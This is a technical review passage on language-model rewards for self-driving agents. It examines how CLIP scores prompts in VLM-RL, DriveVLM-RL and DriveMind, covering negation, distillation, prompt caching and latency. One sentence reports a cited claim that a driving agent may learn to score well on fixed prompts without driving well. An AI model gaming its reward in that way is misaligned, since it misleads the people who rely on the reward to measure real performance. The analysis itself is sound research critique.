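VLM-RL's ideal prompt contains the phrase "no car accidents", and its present prompt describes an accident. A simplified model shows why this matters. Suppose a sentence's embedding is just the sum of its parts, with c for a clear road, a for an accident and t for two cars. Let k stand for the effect of putting "no" in front of "car accidents". Then, ignoring the rescaling to length 1,

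I = c + ka

P = a + t

I − P = c + (k − 1)a − t

If "no" reverses the meaning, as it should, k is −1 and an accident counts twice against the scene. If "no" has no effect, k is 1 and the accident cancels out of the difference. The score then rewards clear roads and penalises pairs of cars, so a crash may score no worse than two cars waiting at a junction.

Deleting "with no car accidents" sets k to 0, which leaves the accident with a weight of −1. Keeping the phrase is therefore better only if k is negative, and the NegBench results suggest that k is closer to 1. Real embeddings don't add up this neatly, and the accident probably carries more weight in the present prompt, which is about little else. Even so, keeping the phrase seems more likely to hurt than help.

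Huang and colleagues plotted VLM-RL's scores for several episodes, and one plot fits the idea of partial cancellation. During a side collision, the language score dropped only because the match with the present prompt rose, while the match with the ideal prompt did not fall noticeably. The words "car accidents" may have raised the ideal prompt's match while "the road is clear" lowered it. Another possible explanation is that most of the image still showed clear road. In a rear-end collision, however, the ideal prompt's match did fall.

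"Clear" expresses an absence too, but a clear road has a recognisable look, and people presumably write captions about empty roads. CLIP is therefore much more likely to score "the road is clear" correctly than "no collisions occur", though a clear road isn't the same as a safe one.

### Word order and relations

The collision sentence contains no negation, but it describes a relation between two cars. Researchers have long suspected that CLIP treats a sentence partly as a bag of words, so its embedding reflects which words occur much more than how they combine. "A car waits for a pedestrian" and "a pedestrian waits for a car" would then get similar scores. *Bi-MCQ* reports that the work on NegCLIP showed this weakness in CLIP-type models and tried to fix it by training on deliberately misleading captions. The CREPE benchmark then tested the same ability more systematically.

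Scrambling the word order does little harm to "two cars have collided with each other", because collision is mutual. An ordinary queue of traffic is a greater risk, because it contains two cars and a road, which is most of what the sentence describes.

VLM-RL's plots suggest that this happens. As the car approaches a stationary vehicle, the match with the collision sentence rises well before any contact. The car then stops safely behind the vehicle and receives its highest reward of the episode. A stationary car can earn that reward only when the language score is low, so CLIP had scored the safe stop somewhat like a crash.

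The mistake was useful in this episode because the car should stop behind a stationary vehicle. On a street lined with parked cars, the same resemblance could lower the target speed unnecessarily.

NegCLIP also shows that fixing one language problem needn't fix another. On the four-caption COCO questions it scored 29%, ten points below the original CLIP. Its embeddings separated captions that mix affirmation and negation, such as "flowers but not cats", better than CLIP's did, but it still chose badly among them. Alhamoud and colleagues suspect that its text and image embeddings are poorly aligned. Comparing the embeddings of two prompts is therefore not enough to tell whether they will rank images correctly, since prompts whose embeddings are far apart can still rank them wrongly.

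### Motion and intent in a still image

The prompt "the car is about to crash" describes the next few seconds, which depend on the car's speed. A single camera frame doesn't contain the speed, though motion blur, brake lights or a pedestrian's posture may provide hints. A car 10 metres behind a stationary van would reach it in about seven seconds at 5 km/h, and in less than one at 50 km/h. If the camera image is the same in both cases, CLIP gives the same score, and a better model or more careful wording wouldn't change that.

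Qu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Found-RL*, call this problem "dynamic blindness". Their system sorts the car's speed into bands and uses the band and the current route command to select a small set of prompts about possible actions. CLIP scores these prompts against the image, and the agent receives a bonus based on the margin between the scores. Speed therefore affects which prompts CLIP compares, even though the image doesn't show it.

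This is a sensible way around the problem, but Found-RL's main result is weak evidence for it. Qu and colleagues report that a small driving network came close to the performance of models with billions of parameters. That network also learned from actions suggested by a vision-language model, so we can't tell from its overall performance how much the prompts contributed.

VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL rely less on CLIP to detect the car's own speed, because their rewards compare the measured speed with the target. However, they lack information about how other road users are moving. A car has reason to brake for a cyclist rolling into a junction but not for one waiting there, and the two may look almost identical in a single frame.

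DriveVLM-RL's prompt generator uses several frames, so its prompts can describe movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. But CLIP compares each prompt with a single frame, which contains no movement.

Scoring a video is the more direct solution. LORD's video version did somewhat better than its still-image version in the densest traffic, but the two used different scoring models, so the difference is only weak evidence that seeing motion helped.

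### Images unlike the training data

ViT-bigG-14 was trained on 2.3 billion images with English captions. Probably few of those images looked like DriveVLM-RL's flat-coloured bird's-eye views, where a crash appears only as touching shapes, without broken glass, smoke or dented metal.

DriveVLM-RL renders this view at 224 × 224 pixels. If the image spanned 50 metres of street, each pixel would cover about 22 centimetres, and a half-metre gap between two cars would be about two pixels wide. CLIP divides the image into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, each of which would cover about 3 metres, so the difference between a close pass and a collision would often fall within a single square.

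Huang and colleagues chose the bird's-eye view because it shows where everything is without one object hiding another. That is a good reason to give it to the driving policy, which learns from such pictures throughout training, but a weaker reason to give it to a frozen scorer, which has not learned from them.

DriveVLM-RL normally uses the front camera image to score prompts written for the current scene. When the bird's-eye view was used instead, the success rate fell from 57% to 43%, and collisions per episode rose from 0.20 to 0.31. This would be expected if CLIP handles coloured maps poorly. However, the 43% comes from a single training run, and the three runs behind the 57% had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so chance could explain the gap. Rocamonde and colleagues could train their hill-climbing task only with realistic textures, which also suggests that CLIP handles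 unrealistic images poorly.

VLM-RL's comparison of four CLIP sizes is harder to interpret because the paper illustrates it with bird's-eye views but elsewhere describes CLIP's input as resized camera images, so its results may not apply to coloured maps. In a side collision, the smallest model's language score stayed around −0.02, while ViT-bigG-14's fell to −0.14. This suggests that larger models can be better at recognising a crash, even if they are no better at negation.

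Model size had a less consistent effect on the driving. The agent trained with the second-largest model averaged only about 2 km/h, while the agent trained with the third-largest was the fastest and crashed the most. If all four models used the same score limits of −0.03 and 0, these differences may reflect where each model's scores fell relative to those limits more than how well it recognised danger.

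### Whether relative scores are enough

A defender of these rewards could reply that the score only has to be lower when the scene is worse, even if CLIP doesn't understand what a crash is. The designer can correct a constant error by moving the limits. NegBench's caption questions also compare different sentences for one image, whereas a reward depends on how the scores for fixed sentences change from image to image. CLIP could score the wrong caption higher for every image and still rank the images correctly.

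The score of −0.14 in the side collision means that the image matched the collision sentence better than the clear-road sentence by 0.28. That is far below VLM-RL's lower limit, so the target speed would be zero. VLM-RL succeeded on 93% of its test routes with both prompts, compared with 75% with only the ideal prompt and 77% with only the present prompt. Using both prompts evidently helped, although we can't tell from the driving results which words were responsible.

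The reply works for constant errors but not for negation. If "collisions occur" and "no collisions occur" have nearly the same embedding, they rank images in nearly the same order. An ideal prompt that says "no collisions occur" would then tend to favour images of collisions, and moving the limits can't reverse that ranking.

NegBench's image-search task is closer to the reward because it ranks many images against one sentence. When Alhamoud and colleagues added a negated statement to COCO captions, CLIP placed the right image in the top five in 48.0% of searches, down from 54.8%. The rest of the caption often identifies the image by itself, so this test can understate the difficulty with negation. They also built a harder test from 10,000 pairs of generated images, each with one image that contains a given object and one that doesn't. On that test, the share of searches with the right image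 in the top five fell by 23 points for NegCLIP and 18 for ConCLIP.

Matched frames from a simulator could show whether CLIP's poor handling of the sentences matters for driving. Each set would show the same street, cars and light, once with a collision, once with a near miss and once with a harmless queue. If the collision scored lowest in almost every set, this weakness wouldn't matter much. Scoring the same frames again without "no" in the ideal prompt would show whether the word affected the scores.

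### Wording rules

The first three rules have reasonable support. The last three are plausible, but nobody has tested them properly on driving prompts.

1. Describe what a good scene looks like, and don't deny what a bad one looks like. "The road is clear" is better than "no collisions occur". The evidence comes from photographs, videos and X-rays, but the effect is large and appears in all of them.

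2. Name every hazard that should lower the score. When VLM-RL's car left the road, its matches with both prompts fell and the language score stayed nearly flat, since neither sentence mentions the edge of the road. A second experiment gives weaker support. Huang and colleagues removed the collision penalties and compared three agents. VLM-RL, whose prompts mention only cars, had the lowest rate of vehicle collisions but the most collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, at 608 during training. DriveVLM-RL, whose generated prompts can name these road users, had 476. But that figure had a standard deviation of 176 across three runs, and VLM-RL's episodes were also about 18% longer.

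3. Don't ask a still image about speed or the future. "The car is about to crash" should give way to something visible, such as "a car is very close in front", with the speed taken from the vehicle's own sensors. A single frame can't supply the speed, so this part of the rule needs no experiment. Whether CLIP scores the replacement sentence well is a separate question.

4. Avoid sentences that depend on who does what to whom. "A pedestrian is on the road" is a safer choice than "the car is yielding to a pedestrian".

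5. Make the two prompts alike except for the danger, so that subtracting one match from the other cancels everything else. "Cars are driving on the road" and "crashed cars are on the road" both mention cars, which should reduce the advantage of an empty street.

6. Score camera images where possible. If the scorer has to use a bird's-eye view, describe what the picture actually contains, for instance "a top-down map with two car shapes touching".

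## Generating present and ideal prompts for each scene

A designer who follows all of these rules still has only two sentences to cover every street, junction and crossing. Those sentences can easily leave out a hazard, and VLM-RL's pair omits cyclists and pedestrians. Wasif and colleagues argue that fixed prompts can't adapt as road conditions change, and that an agent may learn to score well on them without driving well. Huang and colleagues are more concerned with movement and intent, which the same two sentences can't describe in every scene.

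The argument about missing hazards is good, but it also supports writing more fixed prompts. Someone could write one sentence for each kind of road user and let an object detector choose between them. A prompt generator is worth adding only if it identifies things that such a list would miss and CLIP can score them. The claim about agents exploiting fixed prompts has less support, since Wasif and colleagues don't demonstrate an agent doing so.

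### A pedestrian crossing in DriveMind

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing, and a pedestrian has just stepped off the kerb 20 metres ahead. At every time step, CLIP embeds DriveMind's bird's-eye view of the scene, which is coloured by object class. If the embedding is far enough from all the recent ones, DriveMind also sends the image to its prompt generator, SmolVLM-256M, a vision-language model with about 256 million parameters.

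SmolVLM works from a 128 × 128 pixel version of the image, divided into 64 squares. If the view covered 50 metres of street, each square would be about 6 metres wide, longer than most cars, and a pedestrian would be a pixel or two across.

The model writes up to 256 tokens of JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. For the crossing, the output might look like this:

```
{
  "cot_explanation": [
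    "Scene Overview: A pedestrian has stepped onto the crossing.",
    "Risk Assessment: The car may arrive before she is across.",
    "Guidance Summary: Slow down and stop before the crossing."
  ],
  "present_prompt": "A pedestrian is on the crossing ahead.",
  "ideal_prompt": "The crossing ahead is empty."
}
```

The first field is the rationale, or chain of thought. Each token the model writes depends on the earlier ones, so putting the rationale first lets its risk assessment influence the two prompts. A program then extracts the prompts, and a text encoder turns them into embeddings for the language score.

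If the image matches the ideal prompt at 0.22 and the present prompt at 0.26, the score is −0.02. Once the pedestrian has reached the other side, the matches might be 0.25 and 0.21, which gives +0.02. VLM-RL's score might barely change, because neither of its fixed sentences mentions her.

Only the two prompts enter the score, so details that appear only in the rationale have no direct effect on the reward. Wasif and colleagues give an example in which another car follows too closely. They say the reasoning leads to a present prompt that mentions high speed and an ideal prompt that calls for a two-second gap. But the prompts they print are "Close tailgater risks rear-end crash" and "Slow gently and maintain safe gap". The high speed and the two-second gap appear only in the rationale, which CLIP does not receive.

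DriveMind's appendix also has a mismatch between the 512 numbers for a generated prompt and the 2,048 for an image. The simplest explanation is that the system actually used CLIP's own text encoder, as it does for the fixed prompts. A trained layer could also convert 512 numbers into 2,048, but the paper doesn't describe one.

Even if the vectors had equal lengths, cosines between images and sentences would mean something only if training had aligned the two encoders, as CLIP's training does. Suppose two models represent sentences equally well, but one model's space is rotated by 90 degrees relative to the other's. A prompt at (1, 0) in the first space is at (0, 1) in the second. The similarity between any two prompts is the same in both spaces, but this prompt's cosine with an image at (1, 0) in the first space drops from 1 to 0 if the second model encodes the prompt.

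The reported scores are another reason to check which encoder the system used. An average language score of 0.130 means that images matched the ideal prompt better than the present prompt by an average of 0.26. VLM-RL uses the same version of CLIP, and its score limits suggest that ordinary driving scored between −0.03 and 0. This gap is large, though different prompts and images could account for some of it.

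### The same crossing in DriveVLM-RL

When an object detector finds the pedestrian in the front camera image, DriveVLM-RL can call the generator, Qwen3-VL-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, roughly 16 times as many as SmolVLM. The generator receives the detector's list of objects and the last few camera frames (three according to Huang and colleagues, although their formula gives four). If the pedestrian is further from the kerb in each successive frame, the model can infer that she is crossing.

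The model also receives ten reference sentences. Six say that a cyclist, pedestrian or motorcycle "is directly ahead on the road" or "is crossing the road ahead". Three cover construction zones, obstacles and animals, and the last is "The road ahead is clear with no obstacles". None mentions a car, because Huang and colleagues leave conflicts between vehicles mainly to the fixed prompts.

The model writes a brief explanation and then selects a sentence as the present prompt, in this case "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". The ideal prompt is always "the road is clear with no car accidents".

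With a fixed ideal prompt, the generator can't produce a bad goal, and half of the score keeps the same meaning from scene to scene. But a road without car accidents isn't really the opposite of a pedestrian crossing the road. Subtracting one prompt's match score from the other's therefore also captures differences unrelated to the pedestrian, such as how much the image resembles a picture of cars. DriveMind can generate a closer opposite, such as "the crossing ahead is empty", if its generator is good enough.

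Huang and colleagues say in the main text that the generator may adapt the reference sentences or write new ones, but in the appendix they instruct it to copy exactly one of the ten. If it copies, the model can still choose the wrong sentence, but it can't add details or describe anything the ten leave out, such as a child chasing a ball. One output they quote, "A vehicle might suddenly appear", isn't among the ten, so the model may not always have copied.

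The program that reads the answer could also introduce an error. If it finds no reference sentence in the selection field, it searches the whole response, including the explanation. If that search ignores capitalization, an explanation such as "it is unlikely that a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead" would match one of the ten sentences, and the program could pick a description that the model had rejected.

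If the generator only copies, it may add little. The detector already distinguishes people, bicycles, motorcycles and animals, so a lookup table could supply most of the "directly ahead" sentences. Qwen3-VL mainly adds construction zones, obstacles and the judgement that someone is crossing. But CLIP still scores only one frame, and if it gives the "crossing" and "directly ahead" sentences nearly the same embedding, having Qwen3-VL read several frames hardly changes the reward. Huang and colleagues don't compare Qwen3-VL with a lookup table, so their results don't show how much it contributes.

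### How DriveMind trains its small generator

DriveMind relies on distillation to make a small model usable. The teacher is GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that the system reaches over the internet. It receives a bird's-eye view, instructions and a worked example about two crashed cars, and returns a rationale and two prompts. SmolVLM, the student, receives the same image and learns to make the teacher's answer more probable. Its training loss is

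L = −Σ log p(prompt tokens) − λ Σ log p(rationale tokens)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each of the teacher's tokens, given the image and the tokens before it, and λ sets the weight of the rationale. This kind of loss is called cross-entropy. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.3.

Elsewhere in the paper, Wasif and colleagues add a term that compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's, but they say in their implementation notes that they didn't use it. The notes are more plausible, because the term would need the teacher's probabilities as well as its text.

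To save memory, DriveMind trains only small additions to the student, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, keeps W frozen and trains the much smaller tables B and A. If W is 512 × 512, B is 512 × 8 and A is 8 × 512, training changes only 8,192 numbers instead of 262,144. DriveMind adds these tables to the part of SmolVLM that writes text and makes one update for each image.

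How much this saves depends on how often the system still calls the teacher. According to the implementation notes, GPT-4o-mini labels each training image while the agent drives. The system therefore already has the teacher's prompts for those images, so the student may save waiting time but no calls to the teacher. The saving is greater if many calls to the student skip the update, which is optional in the training algorithm, or if distillation happened beforehand, as another passage implies.

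Another drawback is that the student has to write prompts for each new kind of scene before it learns from the teacher's answer. That training can help with similar scenes later, but the system won't call the generator again while their embeddings stay close to a recent scene's.

### What the student can get wrong

A student model reproduces its teacher's mistakes and adds its own. If, hypothetically, the teacher describes 90% of scenes correctly and the student reproduces its meaning 80% of the time, the student is right about 72% of the time, plus any cases where it differs from the teacher and happens to be correct. Wasif and colleagues don't report how often their student agrees with GPT-4o-mini or how often GPT-4o-mini reads a bird's-eye view correctly.

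The loss is also a poor measure of whether a prompt is true. "A cyclist is crossing the road ahead" is wrong but differs from the correct sentence about a pedestrian by one word, so most of its tokens match, while "Someone is walking across the street" is correct but matches few. The loss also covers the rationale, which in the worked example has about four times as many words as the two prompts together. Unless λ is small, much of the training goes into text that CLIP never scores.

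Distillation doesn't improve the student's vision, because the image encoder stays frozen. If SmolVLM reads coloured maps badly at the start, training can teach the text part to make better use of what the encoder provides, but it can't recover details that the encoder has lost. The student can still lower its loss by learning which sentences the teacher usually writes. *Drive-R1*, by Li, Tian and colleagues, describes a related shortcut in models that plan a car's motion. These models rely heavily on history inputs and can seem to plan well without really understanding the images.

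The closest evidence on small generators comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained DriveVLM-RL agents with three sizes of Qwen3-VL. The success rate was 43% with 2 billion parameters, 57% with 4 billion and 60% with 8 billion. They conclude that a generator needs a minimum level of understanding, which the smallest model lacks. They may be right, but chance could also explain both gaps, because the smallest and largest models had only one training run each and the middle one's three runs varied widely.

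This result is also hard to apply to DriveMind. Even the smallest Qwen3-VL has about eight times as many parameters as SmolVLM, and it reads camera images and chooses from ten sentences, whereas SmolVLM composes its own prompts from a map. SmolVLM is trained on this task, though, and Qwen3-VL isn't. The comparison gives some reason to worry about very small generators, but it doesn't measure what distillation preserves.

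### An objective that changes during training

Updating the student also changes the reward. Suppose that early in training the student, SmolVLM, generates "There is a risk of collision" for the crossing. The image has a match score of 0.24 with this sentence and 0.25 with the ideal prompt, so the language score is 0.005. After many updates, the student generates "A pedestrian is on the crossing ahead", which has a match score of 0.30. The image and ideal prompt are the same, but the language score falls to −0.025. The agent therefore receives less reward for the same driving because the student's description has improved.

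DriveMind stores each reward in the replay buffer when the agent earns it. The paper gives the buffer's size as 100,000 steps in one place and 50,000 in another. With about one generator call every 100 steps and a student update at each call, the oldest rewards would come from a student 1,000 or 500 updates behind the current one. The critic then learns from several versions of the objective at once, and its estimate for the crossing falls somewhere between the values those versions would give.

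Training is still possible. If the student's wording settles early, later changes may be small, and the vehicle-state terms don't depend on that wording at all. But a rising language score no longer shows that the driving is improving, because the student may have started to generate vaguer present prompts. One could distinguish these two causes by scoring a fixed set of images with the prompts from each version of the student.

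Huang and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't train Qwen3-VL. Their reward still changes from scene to scene, as it should, but the rule that produces it stays the same, apart from any randomness in the model's wording.

### A harmless scene with an accurate description

DriveMind uses SmolVLM to generate a present prompt that briefly describes the current risk. On a quiet residential street with a few parked cars and nobody on the road, there isn't much risk to describe, so SmolVLM might generate the accurate description "Cars are parked along a quiet street". DriveMind then subtracts the image's match with that sentence.

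Suppose the image matches this prompt at 0.30 and the ideal prompt, "The road ahead is clear with no obstacles", at 0.26. The language score is −0.02. If the present prompt were "Two cars have collided", the match might be 0.20, and the score would be +0.03. The accurate description therefore turns a reward into a penalty, and a more accurate one would increase the penalty.

A present prompt has to be true of the scene and describe something undesirable. One sentence can do both when the scene is hazardous, but when it is harmless, the generator must either describe it accurately, which would penalise a harmless scene, or invent a hazard. Always requiring the generator to name a risk encourages it to invent one, so the output format needs a way to report that there is none. The system could then use a fixed sentence describing a collision.

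DriveVLM-RL has such an option in its list, "The road ahead is clear with no obstacles". The system uses it when, for instance, all the detected objects are more than 50 metres away. But it still treats this sentence as the present prompt and subtracts its match. The generated part of the score becomes

½ cos(v, "the road is clear with no car accidents") − ½ cos(v, "The road ahead is clear with no obstacles")

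The two sentences mean almost the same thing, so their matches should nearly cancel, leaving a much smaller error than in the DriveMind example, though not necessarily zero. If the frame matches the first sentence at 0.25 and the second at 0.28, the result is −0.015. With DriveVLM-RL's example limits, this lowers the target speed by 5% of the maximum even though the road is clear. Setting the generated part to 0 whenever the model selects the clear-road sentence would remove the error.

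### Ideal prompts that give instructions

Wasif and colleagues print four examples of generated prompts. In one, the car ahead brakes sharply, and the prompts are:

- Present: "Car ahead brakes suddenly, risking crash."
- Ideal: "Brake smoothly to keep safe distance."

The ideal prompt is reasonable advice for a driver, but CLIP needs a description of an image, and a still image can't show smooth braking. The words most likely to affect the match are "brake" and "distance", which could fit a picture of a car close ahead with its brake lights on, the hazard the agent should be moving away from.

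The present prompt fits the same picture, so much of the match may cancel when the system subtracts one from the other. The remaining difference is roughly between "smoothly" and "suddenly", and between "safe distance" and "risking crash". Only the distance is visible in a single image, so "There is a wide gap to the car ahead" would be a much better ideal prompt.

All four ideal prompts in these examples are instructions, including "Brake and steer to safe shoulder" for an oncoming car that drifts across the centre line. The likely cause is a mismatch between the prompts that DriveMind gives its two models. The ideal prompt in the teacher's worked example describes a state, a road with no obstacles, but DriveMind instructs SmolVLM to give "brief future guidance", which encourages it to write a command.

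Wasif and colleagues present the commands as an advantage because they describe concrete actions that a car can carry out. The commands would be useful to a model that chose the manoeuvre itself, but CLIP doesn't carry out instructions. DriveMind's reward term for the predicted next image has the same problem, because it still compares "Brake smoothly" with the appearance of a scene. An action can raise the reward only if its expected result looks more like the sentence.

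This problem can't arise in DriveVLM-RL because its ideal prompt always describes a road. The target speed gives the agent an incentive to slow down, so the prompts don't need to mention slowing down.

### Details that the image does not contain

The rationales in the same four examples describe a silver sedan, a red hatchback with flashing brake lights and a blue hatchback that pulls out without signalling. DriveMind's bird's-eye view shows none of these details, because its colours indicate each object's type. One example takes place on a highway, while the training map, Town 2, is a compact town with single-lane roads.

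The examples may be hand-written illustrations, and if so they aren't evidence of what SmolVLM produces. If they came from a teacher that saw camera images, the student had to learn to describe details missing from its own input. If the teacher saw the coloured map, it invented those details. It might also have mistaken a class's map colour for actual paint, for instance if the map draws every vehicle in blue.

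The colours don't appear in the printed present and ideal prompts, so they wouldn't affect the score directly. They can still affect training, because the student is trained to reproduce the rationale. Suppose the teacher calls cars silver in half of its answers, red in 30% and blue in 20%, with no connection to the image. The student's average loss is lowest when it gives the three words those same probabilities, so it learns to guess a colour. If it always writes the most probable word, it will call every car silver.

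The prompts describe movement, such as "brakes suddenly", "drifts over centerline" and "enters lane". A car's position on the map may suggest the last two, but it can't show whether the car is moving. Huang and colleagues saw a related effect when they replaced the front camera with the bird's-eye view in the generated part of their reward. Qwen3-VL tended to choose less informative sentences, for example that a pedestrian was directly ahead when she was crossing.

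The rationales also include advice to signal, switch on hazard lights and sound the horn. The agent controls only the steering, throttle and brake, so no reward can teach it to do these things.

Larger models with camera images can invent hazards too. When Huang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL on every frame, including those with no pedestrian or cyclist in view, it produced warnings such as "A vehicle might suddenly appear" on a clear road. The agent's success rate fell from 57% to 30%, and its collisions rose from 0.20 to 0.50 per episode. They attribute the decline to the false warnings and to the extra processing, which delayed the rewards. It is unclear how much of the decline came from the invented hazards, because both changes happened at once and there was only a single training run.

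## When to write new prompts and when to reuse cached ones

Calling the generator on every frame is slow as well as harmful. DriveMind's generator takes about three seconds per call, so DriveMind calls it only when the scene looks unlike recent ones and otherwise reuses earlier prompts. DriveVLM-RL has no prompt cache. It calls its generator when a detector finds certain kinds of object, and on all other frames the generated part of its score is 0.

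### DriveMind's novelty trigger

DriveMind keeps a buffer of K image embeddings and a prompt cache with the last K pairs of prompts. At every step, it does the following:

1. CLIP turns the bird's-eye view into an embedding, v.
2. The system computes the novelty score, which is the distance from v to the nearest embedding v′ in the buffer: Δ = min ‖v − v′‖.
3. If Δ is greater than a threshold δ, the generator writes a new pair of prompts. The embedding v replaces the oldest one in the buffer, and the new pair replaces the oldest pair in the cache.
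4. Otherwise, the system reuses the pair from the last trigger.

For embeddings of length 1, a distance of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.98.

Wasif and colleagues set δ at a high quantile of the novelty scores from a warm-up phase. With the 99th percentile, for example, about one step in 100 would trigger the generator, as long as later scores had the same distribution. The quantile controls how often the generator runs, but it doesn't establish that a scene above the threshold needs a new prompt. The warm-up is also slightly circular, because the scores depend on what is in the buffer, which depends on a threshold that hasn't been set yet. Anyone reproducing the system would need a provisional rule during the warm-up.

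The buffer starts out filled with random embeddings. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given image embedding, at a distance of about 1.4, so the first real frame should always trigger a request for new prompts. Until they arrive, the system presumably uses the fixed pair in its cache. Wasif and colleagues give "the car is about to crash" and "no collisions occur" as examples of this pair, which require CLIP to predict the future and handle negation.

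The paper is inconsistent about which frames enter the buffer. Its update formula adds an embedding only after a trigger, but another passage describes a sliding window that stores every frame. Suppose a slowly developing hazard moves the embedding by 0.01 per step in a constant direction, and δ is 0.2. If every frame is stored, the nearest entry is always the previous frame, so Δ stays at 0.01 and the generator never runs. If only triggering frames are stored, the change accumulates and the generator runs after about 20 steps. Wasif and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may miss slowly evolving hazards, which is a much bigger problem if every frame is stored. The examples below follow the update formula.

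With either rule, distance measures a change in appearance, which may have little to do with danger. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb changes a few pixels of the map, while a turn into an unfamiliar but empty street changes most of it, so the trigger could easily fire for the turn and not for the pedestrian. Wasif and colleagues also warn that cluttered surroundings may set it off too often.

### DriveVLM-RL's object gate

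DriveVLM-RL runs a small object detector, YOLOv8s, on the front camera image. The gate opens if the detector finds a person, bicycle, motorcycle, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra or giraffe. This suits the pedestrian at the kerb better, because she can open the gate even if she barely changes the overall image.

The gate can't respond to a hazard outside its eleven classes. Two of the generator's ten reference sentences are "A construction zone is ahead" and "An obstacle is on the road", but the classes include neither construction zones nor obstacles. The generator can choose those sentences only when a person, bicycle, motorcycle or animal is also in view. Otherwise, Huang and colleagues use the fixed prompts, which describe car accidents.

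The recording of a real car driving around an obstacle doesn't fit this rule. In the recording, the gate opens when the obstacle enters a "critical forward region", and the generator selects the obstacle sentence, but the gate's definition includes neither a region nor obstacles. Perhaps the demonstration used a different rule, or the detector assigned something in the scene to one of the eleven classes.

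The gate also opens for people who pose no danger, such as somebody walking well away from the road. In four test episodes, it opened on 10.6%, 45.8%, 12.4% and 65.9% of frames, or 46% of all frames combined. In the busiest episode, it avoided only about a third of the generator calls.

Huang and colleagues offer a theorem to show that the gate preserves the information in the generated reward. Under the theorem, if the detector opens the gate on a fraction ρ of dangerous frames, the average reward with the gate is at least ρ times the average without it. The proof assumes that the average reward is at least as high on frames that open the gate as on dangerous frames in general. The theorem also assumes that the generated reward is never negative in dangerous scenes, but the researchers' plots show it falling well below zero when a cyclist appears.

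When rewards are negative, the theorem guarantees almost the opposite of what its name suggests. Suppose half of the dangerous frames should receive −0.02 and the other half −0.10, and the detector finds only the milder half, so ρ is 0.5. The average reward is −0.06 without the gate and −0.01 with it. The inequality holds because −0.01 is greater than 0.5 × −0.06 = −0.03, but the gate has removed five-sixths of the penalty, including all of it for the worst frames.

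### When the car returns to an earlier scene

DriveMind's cache has a different problem when the car returns to a place it has recently left. Suppose δ is 0.2. The car meets a van blocking the lane (scene A), then a pedestrian on a crossing (scene B), then drives around the block and meets the van again.

| Step | Scene | Distance to nearest stored embedding | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
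| 100 | A, the van | 0.45 | Writes prompts about the van |
| 200 | B, the pedestrian | 0.40 | Writes prompts about the pedestrian |
| 300 | A again | 0.05 | Reuses the prompts about the pedestrian |

At step 300, A's embedding is still in the buffer, so the scene isn't novel and the generator doesn't run. The published algorithm then reuses the prompts from the last trigger, which was B.

The error can reverse the sign of the language score. Suppose an image matches "A van is blocking the lane" at 0.29 and "The lane ahead is free" at 0.24, so the correct score is −0.025. If the system instead uses "A pedestrian is on the crossing ahead" and "The crossing ahead is empty", which the same image matches at 0.19 and 0.23, the score becomes +0.02.

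How much this matters depends on the weight of the language score. DriveMind describes this weight as much smaller than that of the vehicle-state product, but its implementation notes set both to 1. At that weight, the agent earns 0.045 too much per step in the van scene, while the product contributes at most 1. This error is modest but persists until a new scene triggers the generator. The agent probably also revisits places often, since Town 2 is compact and an episode can last 3,000 metres.

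A larger buffer makes the problem worse, because the system recognises more old scenes and so writes fewer new prompts. With K = 1, the problem disappears because the buffer contains only B, the van is far from it, and the generator runs again. *React When You Need To* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison for robots whose model plans several movements at a time. Their system measures how much the scene has changed since the model last ran, and runs the model early if the change is significant. They report an average success rate of 95%, 55 percentage points above the strongest alternative. Those results are for robot control and don't measure how well the rule would work for rewards.

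DriveMind could solve this with less computation. The prompts for A are probably still in the cache, since the buffer and the cache both hold K entries and drop the oldest at each trigger. The system has already found the nearest embedding to compute Δ, so it could reuse that embedding's prompt pair. The code may do this, since the latency figures include 0.11 milliseconds for a "prompt-cache lookup" and there is little reason to keep K pairs if the system only uses the latest one. But the text and the pseudocode both specify the last pair.

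Using the nearest cached pair would still fail if a familiar place had a new hazard. For example, if a pedestrian steps out beside a van but the embedding barely changes, the system retrieves the old prompts about the van. Storing the detected object classes with each entry and requiring them to match those in the current scene might catch such cases.

### What a three-second generator does to the timing

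Wasif and colleagues timed 1,000 consecutive steps of DriveMind in Town 2. An ordinary step took 9.06 milliseconds, and generating prompts took another 2,975 when the trigger fired. They report about one trigger per 100 steps, which adds an average of 29.75 milliseconds to each step:

9.06 + 2,975.23 / 100 = 38.81 milliseconds

The DriveMind paper concludes from an average step time of 38.81 milliseconds that the system can run at about 25 steps per second. The trigger rate is a rough estimate, because 1,000 steps would include only about ten triggers. The bigger problem is that hardly any step takes the average time. About 99 in 100 take 9 milliseconds, and the other takes almost three seconds if the system waits for its prompts. At DriveMind's average speed of 19.4 km/h, a real car would travel 16 metres in that time without a new command.

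DriveMind avoids the wait by running the generator in a background thread. The car keeps receiving commands, but at 9.06 milliseconds per step, the new prompts take about 328 steps to arrive. Until then, the reward still uses the old ones. At one trigger per 100 steps, about three more requests arrive before the generator finishes the first.

Over a million steps, the trigger would then produce about 10,000 requests, but the generator could complete only about 3,000. Queuing the rest would delay each new prompt more than the one before, and dropping them would leave most novel scenes without their own prompts. The generator could keep up only if triggers came at least 328 steps apart on average.

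In training, however, steps take much longer than 9 milliseconds, because the computer also has to simulate the town and update the networks. Wasif and colleagues report that a million steps took about 56 hours, or roughly 202 milliseconds per step. At that speed, one generation spans about 15 steps. If the trigger rate was the same as in the timing test, the generator would be busy only 15% of the time and no lasting backlog would form, but about 15 steps in every 100 would still use prompts from before the latest trigger.

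How far the car travels in those 15 steps depends on the simulator's clock. CARLA has a synchronous mode in which simulated time advances only when the client program triggers the next step. If each step covered 0.05 simulated seconds, 15 steps would take 0.75 seconds, and a car at 19.4 km/h would travel about 4 metres. If the program paused until the prompts arrived, the car wouldn't move. Wasif and colleagues don't report which mode they used or how long each simulated step was.

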